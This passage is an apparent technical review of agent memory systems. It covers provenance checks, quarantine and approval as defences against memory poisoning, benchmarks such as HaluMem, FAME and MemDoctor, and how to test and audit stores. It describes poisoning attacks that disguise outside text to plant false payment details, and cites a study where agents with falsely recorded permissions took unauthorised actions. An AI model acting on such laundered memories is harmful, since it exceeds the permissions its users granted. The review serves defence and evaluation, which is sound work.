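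Louck tested this on eight models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of those using the three disguises succeeded. With the checks, no attack succeeded in 192 trials of each kind. This result mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since it blocks any risky action that depends on unsupported outside text. In a related test, the agents completed 96% of ordinary tasks with or without the checks, but only 77% when Louck removed the option for trusted sources to confirm claims.

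Recording which entries derive from which isn't enough to keep false claims out if a model decides the links. *MemLineage* (2026) cryptographically signs every entry and records these links, adding less than a millisecond per operation. In Louck's tests, a design of this type still let through 47% of the disguised attacks because rewording could break the link to the outside source.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* also found that readable labels were too weak on their own. When small models wrote the source into the text of each memory and no software checked the action, 97 to 100% of attacks in the invented scenarios succeeded. The labels in AuthMem-Bench, which came with rules for their use, worked much better.

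### Quarantine, approval and their costs

When the software can't determine whether an entry is safe, it can quarantine the entry so that ordinary searches don't find it. Faizan proposes scoring new entries for risk and sending the riskiest to quarantine or to the user. Some of the signals are phrases such as "from now on", which an attacker can leave out. Others are harder to avoid, such as a conflict with an existing entry or a change to payment details. The point values are Faizan's own, and nobody has tested how many false entries they would catch.

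Asking the user for approval works only if they pay attention. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* lists long-term confirmation fatigue among the things it didn't measure, and people who see a request for every new entry may well start approving them without reading them. It makes more sense to ask only when an outside claim would affect a risky action, and to show the exact value and its source. For example, "Pay account 4471, which comes only from an online directory?" gives the user specific details to check, which "Save this memory?" does not.

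All these defences depend on correct labels. When the researchers removed 20% of the source records, their software still blocked every attack but completed only 81% of the legitimate actions that users had approved. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Louck's checks apply only to actions, so even with correct labels a poisoned entry can bias an answer. The agent might recommend the wrong supplier, even though the checks would stop it from paying that supplier. Answers based on outside text should therefore name the source.

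The purchasing agent would quarantine the directory's account number and keep using the one already on file. Before paying the new account, it would need either confirmation from two trusted sources, such as the company's own supplier register and the bank, or the user's approval of that exact payment. If the listing proves false, the agent should withdraw whatever it inferred from the listing and check everything else it saved from the same directory.

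## Testing whether a memory keeps facts and inferences apart

A developer needs to test whether source fields, dependency links and quarantine keep facts and inferences apart. A test that only counts right answers can miss failures. For example, an agent that has stored "The supplier's move to Leeds caused 14 late orders" has combined an observed count with an inferred cause, but it could still correctly answer how many orders were late.

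### What the standard benchmarks measure

Developers usually rank memory systems on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and BEAM. LongMemEval has 500 questions, and its common version pairs each with about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations between invented people. Mem0's *Understanding Memory Benchmark for Production AI Agents* explains that tests like these, including those modelled on BEAM, hide facts in a made-up history. The score is the share of questions for which the right fact appears in the retrieved text or the answer.

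Some LoCoMo questions require a guess to answer correctly. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites the reference answer "Middle-class or wealthy", though nothing in the conversation states this. A system that stored the guess as a plain fact would score as well as one that marked it as an inference, and a system that declined to guess would lose the point.

LoCoMo can also penalise careful attribution. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) checked 1,540 of its questions and found 99 errors in the answer key, including 24 answers that credit a statement to the wrong speaker. A memory that records speakers correctly will contradict the key on those 24. Another 446 questions have no answer in the conversation, so the system should refuse to answer them. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of these have an empty reference answer, and a scoring program distributed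 with Mem0's code marks even a correct refusal as wrong.

When an answer is wrong, the score doesn't show where the error arose. *EvalMem* (September 2026) traced the wrong answers of seven memory systems, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. On LoCoMo, 7.7% of all questions involved an error in storing the fact, 22.1% in retrieving it and 6.5% in using it. Some questions involved more than one of these errors.

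An agent can recall information well and still misjudge its status. In their study of ignored proposals, Chen and colleagues found that MemOS, a memory system running with Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 0.75 on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts but only 0.11 at telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. To earn a point, the agent had to act on the accepted proposal and ask about the ignored one, so an agent that always acted or always asked would have scored zero.

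In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to conclusion. Three recent methods each test part of that chain.

### HaluMem scores each stage separately

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in November 2025, checks what a system has stored after each session instead of waiting for the final answer. It uses 20 invented users, each with a life history of changing jobs, health and tastes, which a model turned into conversations. The medium-length set has 30,073 exchanges, 14,948 facts that a system should store or update, and 3,467 questions. The long set adds irrelevant conversations until each user's history reaches about a million tokens.

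The conversations also contain distractors, which are false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. A good memory shouldn't store them as facts about the user. The researchers tested Mem0 (with and without its graph), Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. GPT-4o wrote the answers and judged the results. The table shows results for the medium set. Its third column is 100% minus the benchmark's score for resisting distractors.

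| System | True memories stored | Distractors stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | Not available | Not available | Not available | 47.3% | 55.5% |

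The second and third columns show that Mem0 stored the assistant's unconfirmed statements about as often as true memories, and that Memobase and Supermemory stored unconfirmed statements more often than true memories. Only MemOS stored true memories clearly more often, and it comes from MemTensor, the company where several of the researchers work. The comparison is rough because the benchmark scores the two kinds of memory differently.

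Most failed updates were omissions. On the medium set, every system made wrong updates in less than 1.2% of cases, but omitted between 37% and 94% of the updates it should have made. The researchers warn against reading the low rate of wrong updates as a success, because a system can't wrongly update a fact it never stored.

HaluMem comes close to measuring false upgrades, but it rewards a system for ignoring a distractor and gives no separate credit for an entry such as "The assistant mentioned this, and the user did not confirm it." The results also describe products as they were about a year ago.

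### FAME asks counterfactual questions

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether an agent applies what it has learned in situations where that knowledge no longer holds. The paper calls this error false memory, a narrower sense than "a false entry in the store". Its method, FAME, keeps the agent's memory fixed and changes the question. For example, if an agent has learned to drive in the United States, the tester asks what it would do in Britain.

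In one experiment, the memory held six film reviews labelled positive or negative, and every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The researchers then asked the model about negative reviews with the tag and positive reviews without it. A model that had learned to rely on the tag would misjudge both. In another experiment, higher version numbers meant older software according to the memory, and the researchers tested whether the model reverted to the usual convention.

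FAME doesn't wait for the answer. It reads the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network that represent what it has processed so far, and measures how far the new question moves them:

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*M*₋ᵢ + *q*′) − *h*(*M*₋ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)]

Here *N* is the number of examples in memory, *q*ᵢ is the question from example *i*, *M*₋ᵢ is the memory without that example, *q*′ is the counterfactual question and *h* gives the hidden state. The tester decides in advance whether the model's conclusion should change. If it should stay the same, FAME flags a false memory when Δ leaves the memory's normal range. If it should change, FAME flags a false memory when Δ doesn't move far enough towards the new answer.

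The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that the method gives a false memory a higher score than a sound one when both are randomly chosen. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Test | FAME | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading tag kept, meaning changed | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Misleading tag removed, meaning kept | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews replaced by tweets | 0.87 | 0.79 |
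| Memory conflicts with the usual version numbering | 0.76 | 0.65 |

On harder tests based on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, FAME scored between 0.72 and 0.86.

The first row overstates FAME's advantage. One of the simple alternatives measured only the size of the shift and scored 0.078. On this test the model's output should shift, so a small shift is the warning sign. Reversing that measure would give 1 − 0.078 = 0.922, the same score as FAME. Much of FAME's gain on this row may come from knowing in advance which way the output should shift.

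The main tests used a Llama model with three billion parameters, and FAME requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface don't normally provide. FAME also can't be used to determine whether a stored claim came from a user or a guess. But a developer can use counterfactual questions without the hidden states. If the purchasing agent has learned to compare delivery times when a late supplier has recently moved, the developer can give it a late supplier that hasn't moved and see whether it looks for another cause. How sure the agent sounds isn't a reliable guide, because Tran and colleagues found that the model's confidence was similar for correct answers and answers based on false memories.

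### MemDoctor injects known errors

Testers can measure the harm one bad memory entry does by injecting an error. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) did this with an assistant that remembers text and images. The assistant ran on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a medium-sized open model, which also made the edits and judged the answers.

For each test, the researchers chose a question that the assistant had answered correctly and rewrote the memory entries that supported the answer. The rewritten entries either stated a plausible wrong value (a distortion) or left out the fact (an omission). The assistant then continued through the rest of the conversation, merging and retrieving entries as usual, before answering the question again.

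Changing an entry can alter later answers even if its facts stay the same, because the model receives different text. The researchers therefore repeated each run with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences. Across 133 distortions, the assistant answered wrongly in 45% of cases, compared with 2% after harmless edits, a difference of 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). Omissions raised the failure rate by 25 points.

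In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the assistant quoted the distorted entry as evidence. A check that tests only whether an answer cites a stored entry would have passed almost all of them. Distortions raised failures by 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another intact entry or image did.

In the second half of MemDoctor, the model searches for its own errors by tracing an answer back to the memory entry it came from. Without being told that an answer was wrong, the model detected no error in two-thirds of the distortion cases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that detecting errors stated consistently throughout a memory store probably requires a signal from outside it.

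The distortions in that study changed values, such as a name or a date. A tester could use the same design for memories that drop the user's doubt. They could replace "The user thinks the supplier has moved" with "The supplier has moved", use a reordered version of the original sentence as the control, and count how many more contracts the agent sends to Leeds than with the control.

### A test plan

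No published benchmark covers all of the following steps, but each draws on a method that researchers have used.

1. **Plant claims with a known source and certainty.** Write several versions of each conversation that differ in one respect, as Zhan and colleagues did for the claim's source. In one version the user says that the supplier has moved, in another they say it has probably moved, and in a third the claim comes from a pasted email. Include a version without the claim. Use invented companies, and decide in advance which claims are true.
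2. **Inspect the stored entries.** Do this before asking the agent anything. Mark each claim as lost, kept with its source and doubt intact, or upgraded. Search the store using the wording of the original message as well as the question, because *EvalMem* found that an ordinary search missed 29.8% of the facts that were in the store. The fuller search missed 4.4%.
3. **Retrieve after a delay.** Add unrelated sessions, let the system consolidate its memory, and start a new session. Ask where the supplier is, how the agent knows, and whether anyone has checked. Add some questions that the history can't answer, which can reveal invented entries.
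4. **Observe an action.** Ask the agent to send a contract or place an order, using tools that record the action without carrying it out. If it acts wrongly, repeat the request with only the faulty entry corrected.
5. **Correct a premise.** In some cases, have the supplier say outright that it never moved. In others, mention the change only indirectly, as *STALE* does.
6. **Check what else changes.** Before the correction, list every entry that should be withdrawn and every entry that should stay. Afterwards, compare the list with the store and repeat the action.

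Steps 2 and 4 can give very different results. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a November study, users made a passing remark about something such as anxiety or numbers, and the assistant wrote its own notes. With five models, 78% to 100% of the notes described the remark as a lasting trait. The researchers then counted how often later answers left out information that the user needed for a decision. Compared with the same chat without the remark, omissions clearly rose only for DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points. For Gemini, most of the increase appeared even without the remark. Without that control, the researchers would have wrongly attributed that part of the increase to the remark.

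Replaying a request with a corrected memory makes it much clearer whether the memory caused the agent's action. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (September 2026) gave agents memories that wrongly recorded a permission, and the agents took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced those memories with exact ones and changed nothing else, the agents did so in 1 of 390 trials.

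Step 6 will probably give poor results at first. *MEME*, a benchmark of 100 short histories, tests whether memory systems also update dependent facts when a fact changes. In their default settings, six systems averaged 2.9% on these questions and 1.4% on questions where a change had made an earlier answer uncertain. PACMI did far better, but people had supplied its links.

### Measures and formulas

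Six of the measures are simple proportions:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Retention | Claims kept ÷ claims planted |
| False-upgrade rate, all claims | Claims upgraded ÷ claims planted |
| False-upgrade rate, kept claims | Claims upgraded ÷ claims kept |
| Source accuracy | Kept claims that name the right source ÷ claims kept |
| Precision of retraction | Entries rightly withdrawn ÷ all entries withdrawn |
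| Recall of retraction | Entries rightly withdrawn ÷ all entries that should have been withdrawn |

An entry that names no source counts as wrong for source accuracy. "Claims kept" includes upgraded claims, because they are still in memory even though they are no longer marked as uncertain.

The correct retraction in the truth-maintenance example was to withdraw two conclusions, the suspicion about the delays and the plan to send the contract to Leeds, and keep the other two. An agent that withdraws all four has a recall of 2/2 but a precision of 2/4. One that withdraws only the contract plan has a precision of 1/1 but a recall of 1/2. Either figure reported alone would give one of these agents a perfect score.

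Calibration is about whether stated confidence matches how often claims are true. Sort the entries into groups with similar confidence, then calculate

calibration gap = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |*p*ᵦ − *t*ᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of entries in a group, *N* is the total, *p*ᵦ is the group's average confidence and *t*ᵦ is the share that are true. Suppose an agent gives 40 entries a confidence of 0.9 and 28 of them (70%) are true, then gives another 60 entries 0.6 and 36 of them (60%) are true. The gap is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08.

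A small gap doesn't show that the agent can tell true entries from false ones. In this example 64 of the 100 entries are true, so an agent that gave every entry a probability of 0.64 would have no gap, but its probabilities wouldn't indicate which entries to doubt. The formula applies only to probabilities. If the store uses words such as "probably" instead, the tester can report how often claims with each word were true.

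### Two hundred hedged claims

Suppose a tester plants 200 hedged claims. The system keeps 120 of them, but stores 45 of those as facts, without the hedge. Retention is 60% (120/200). The false-upgrade rate is 22.5% of all planted claims (45/200), or 37.5% of those kept (45/120).

Both rates are correct. The first is the chance that a new hedged remark will be stored as if it were certain. The second is the chance that a kept claim has lost its hedge, which matters more to an agent reading the store. With 120 kept claims, the second rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 46%.

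Now compare two other systems on the same 200 claims:

| System | Kept | Stored as flat facts | Kept with doubt intact | Upgraded, of all claims | Upgraded, of kept claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 45 | 75 | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15% | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

B removes the doubt from three-quarters of the claims it retains, and C retains none, yet B scores better than A on the rate for all claims and C scores perfectly. A developer who tuned a system only to reduce this rate could succeed by making it forget claims.

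In HaluMem, when irrelevant conversations lengthened the history, Mem0's resistance to distractors rose from 56.8% to 87.7%, but the share of true memories it stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. MemOS stored more true memories and more distractors with the longer history. Testers should therefore report retention beside every false-upgrade rate, and also plant plain, well-supported claims to check that the system still remembers them.

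### When a model does the judging

Checking thousands of entries by hand is slow, so most researchers use a language model as the judge. Its reliability depends on the kind of answer it judges. In *EverMemOS* (2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with human reviewers on more than 98% of judgements about 50 ordinary answers. When penfieldlabs gave the same model deliberately wrong answers to LoCoMo questions, the model caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague answers that had the right topic and none of the details.

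An answer that drops a hedge is closer to the second kind of error, because it still has the right topic and most of the right words. *A-TMA* (2026) compared a Llama 3.3 70B judge with a human on 100 answers and found that the remaining disagreements were mostly about partial credit, including for answers that left out a required qualifier. Judges can also mark down cautious answers. *LazyMem* (2026) describes a judge that ignored a correct answer because the system had added that "no exact date is given".

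Different judges also make different mistakes. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, the judge DeepSeek-R1 accepted 21 wrong answers, while another judge, POLLUX, accepted 2 and more often marked good answers down. Changing the judge could therefore change a system's score even if its memory stayed the same.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of entries and measure the judge against them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two quantities for this. One is the share of real cases that the judge catches, *s*₁, and the other is the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes, *s*₀. If the judge flags a share *f* of entries, the usual correction is

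true rate = (*f* + *s*₀ − 1) / (*s*₁ + *s*₀ − 1)

In the example, the judge flagged 37.5% of the kept claims. If it catches 90% of upgrades and correctly passes 90% of sound entries, the corrected rate is (0.375 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or about 34%. If it catches 80% of upgrades and correctly passes 95% of sound entries, the rate is about 43%. The confidence interval must also be wider, because *s*₁ and *s*₀ are only estimated from the sample.

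A developer comparing two memory systems should check the judge's accuracy on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rate is the same for both, and notes that a small bias can determine which system scores higher when the two are close. Someone should also read the replies that the scoring program couldn't interpret, since a bug in handling them once exaggerated one of Kwon's results.

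Narrow questions help here too. The judge can see the original message beside the entry and answer whether the entry names the speaker, whether it keeps the hedge, and whether it adds a cause that the message doesn't state. Source accuracy doesn't need a judge, because ordinary code can compare the source field with the planted source.

### Repeated runs and long use

Models can give different answers to the same question, so one run of each test isn't enough. Of the 267 wrong answers that Jiang and colleagues examined after injecting errors, 209 became correct when the researchers restored the original fact. Another 55 were due to chance or also appeared after a harmless edit. Without these checks, the researchers would have blamed about a fifth of the wrong answers on errors that hadn't caused them.

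Each repeat of a test should start from an empty store and include writing, consolidation and action. Repeating only the last question measures how much the answer varies, but not how much the stored entries vary. Testers should report the spread of results as well as the average.

Testing ten conversations is more informative than repeating one conversation ten times. Claims from the same conversation tend to survive or fail together, but the interval of 29 to 46% was calculated as if they were independent. A rough correction is to divide the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of kept claims per conversation and *r* is the correlation between their results. If the 120 kept claims came from 20 conversations and *r* were 0.1, they would be as informative as 80 independent claims, and the interval would widen to about 28 to 48%.

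Most tests are also much shorter than real use. The 115,000 tokens that accompany a LongMemEval question fit in the context window of many current models, so these models can answer without a memory store. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports that even the strongest systems scored only in the low 20s out of 100 on the company's own benchmark when they had to remember information over about three months. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

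Repetition matters as well as length. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* varied how often later messages in its procurement tests repeated a permission that was no longer valid. Agents' memories recorded a false permission in 0.5% of cases with no repeats, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. A long test should therefore include reminders of old plans, late corrections and several rounds of consolidation. If the agent writes reflections, the tester can also count how many are near-copies of earlier ones.

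The test must not change the memory it measures. If the agent saves its answers to the tester's questions, each check adds entries to the store. *EvalMem* avoids this by asking its questions at the end of each session through a channel that can't write to memory. A developer without such a channel can copy the store, question the agent using the copy, and then delete the copy.

### Auditing a live store

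Testers didn't plant the claims in a memory store that is in daily use, so there is no answer key for them. The developer may have no way to find out whether the supplier really moved, but an audit can still check whether each entry goes beyond its evidence.

The best published example is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The researchers, a different team from the one that tested OpenClaw, collected ChatGPT records that 80 users had requested under European privacy law and then donated. They traced 2,050 memory entries to the messages that triggered them. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries. The researchers judged that 84% of all entries were directly grounded in what the user had written.

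The 84% figure is only partly reassuring, because roughly 330 entries still went beyond the user's words to some degree. The grounded entries could also be false, since users can be mistaken about themselves. About half of all entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, which is hard for an outsider to check.

In another live audit, described in *mem0-vigil-recall*, a developer known as jamebobob (2026) reviewed all 10,134 entries that a modified copy of Mem0 had stored for a personal agent over 32 days, and classed 97.8% as junk. This looks much worse than the previous result, but it isn't a rate of false entries, because accurate records of trivial things also count as junk. A very small model, Gemma 2 2B, had extracted the entries for the first 20 days.

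An auditor needs to see the whole memory store, but users of commercial assistants may not be able to. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a November study, gave assistants personal details and then looked for them in the user-visible memory pages. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the details and Claude's showed 25.3%, while Gemini's and Copilot's showed none. Asking detailed questions in the chat raised the share found by an average of 21 percentage points. An audit of the memory page alone could therefore miss the entries that most need checking.

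Developers who control the store can estimate the false-upgrade rate among kept claims by comparing a random sample of entries with the messages or tool results they cite. This method can't estimate retention, because lost claims aren't in the store. To estimate retention, developers have to draw a random sample from the evidence log, pick out the claims worth keeping and look for them in memory.

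Two people should label each sampled entry separately, using categories such as "stated by the source", "lost its hedge", "wrong source", "inferred" and "evidence missing". Real conversations are harder to label than test cases. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), two labellers judged whether conversations contained a compact source that someone could check. They agreed on a set of clear examples but on only half of 50 real conversations, which is little better than chance. If labellers disagree that much, the categories need clearer definitions before anyone reports how often each one occurs.

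Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the whole store has few. If an audit of *n* independent entries finds none, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the store's error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 entries and 1% for 300. Entries that can trigger payments or contracts are rare, so a random sample may contain none of them, and the auditor should check them separately.

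The auditor can also find out whether some entries are true by rerunning a query, calling the supplier or asking the user. These entries won't represent the whole store, because easily checked claims differ from guesses about motives or causes. The auditor should therefore report both the share of sampled entries that their evidence supports and the share of checkable entries that proved true. In the purchasing agent's store, "The user said that the supplier had moved to Leeds" would pass the first check, and "The supplier is in Leeds" would fail both.
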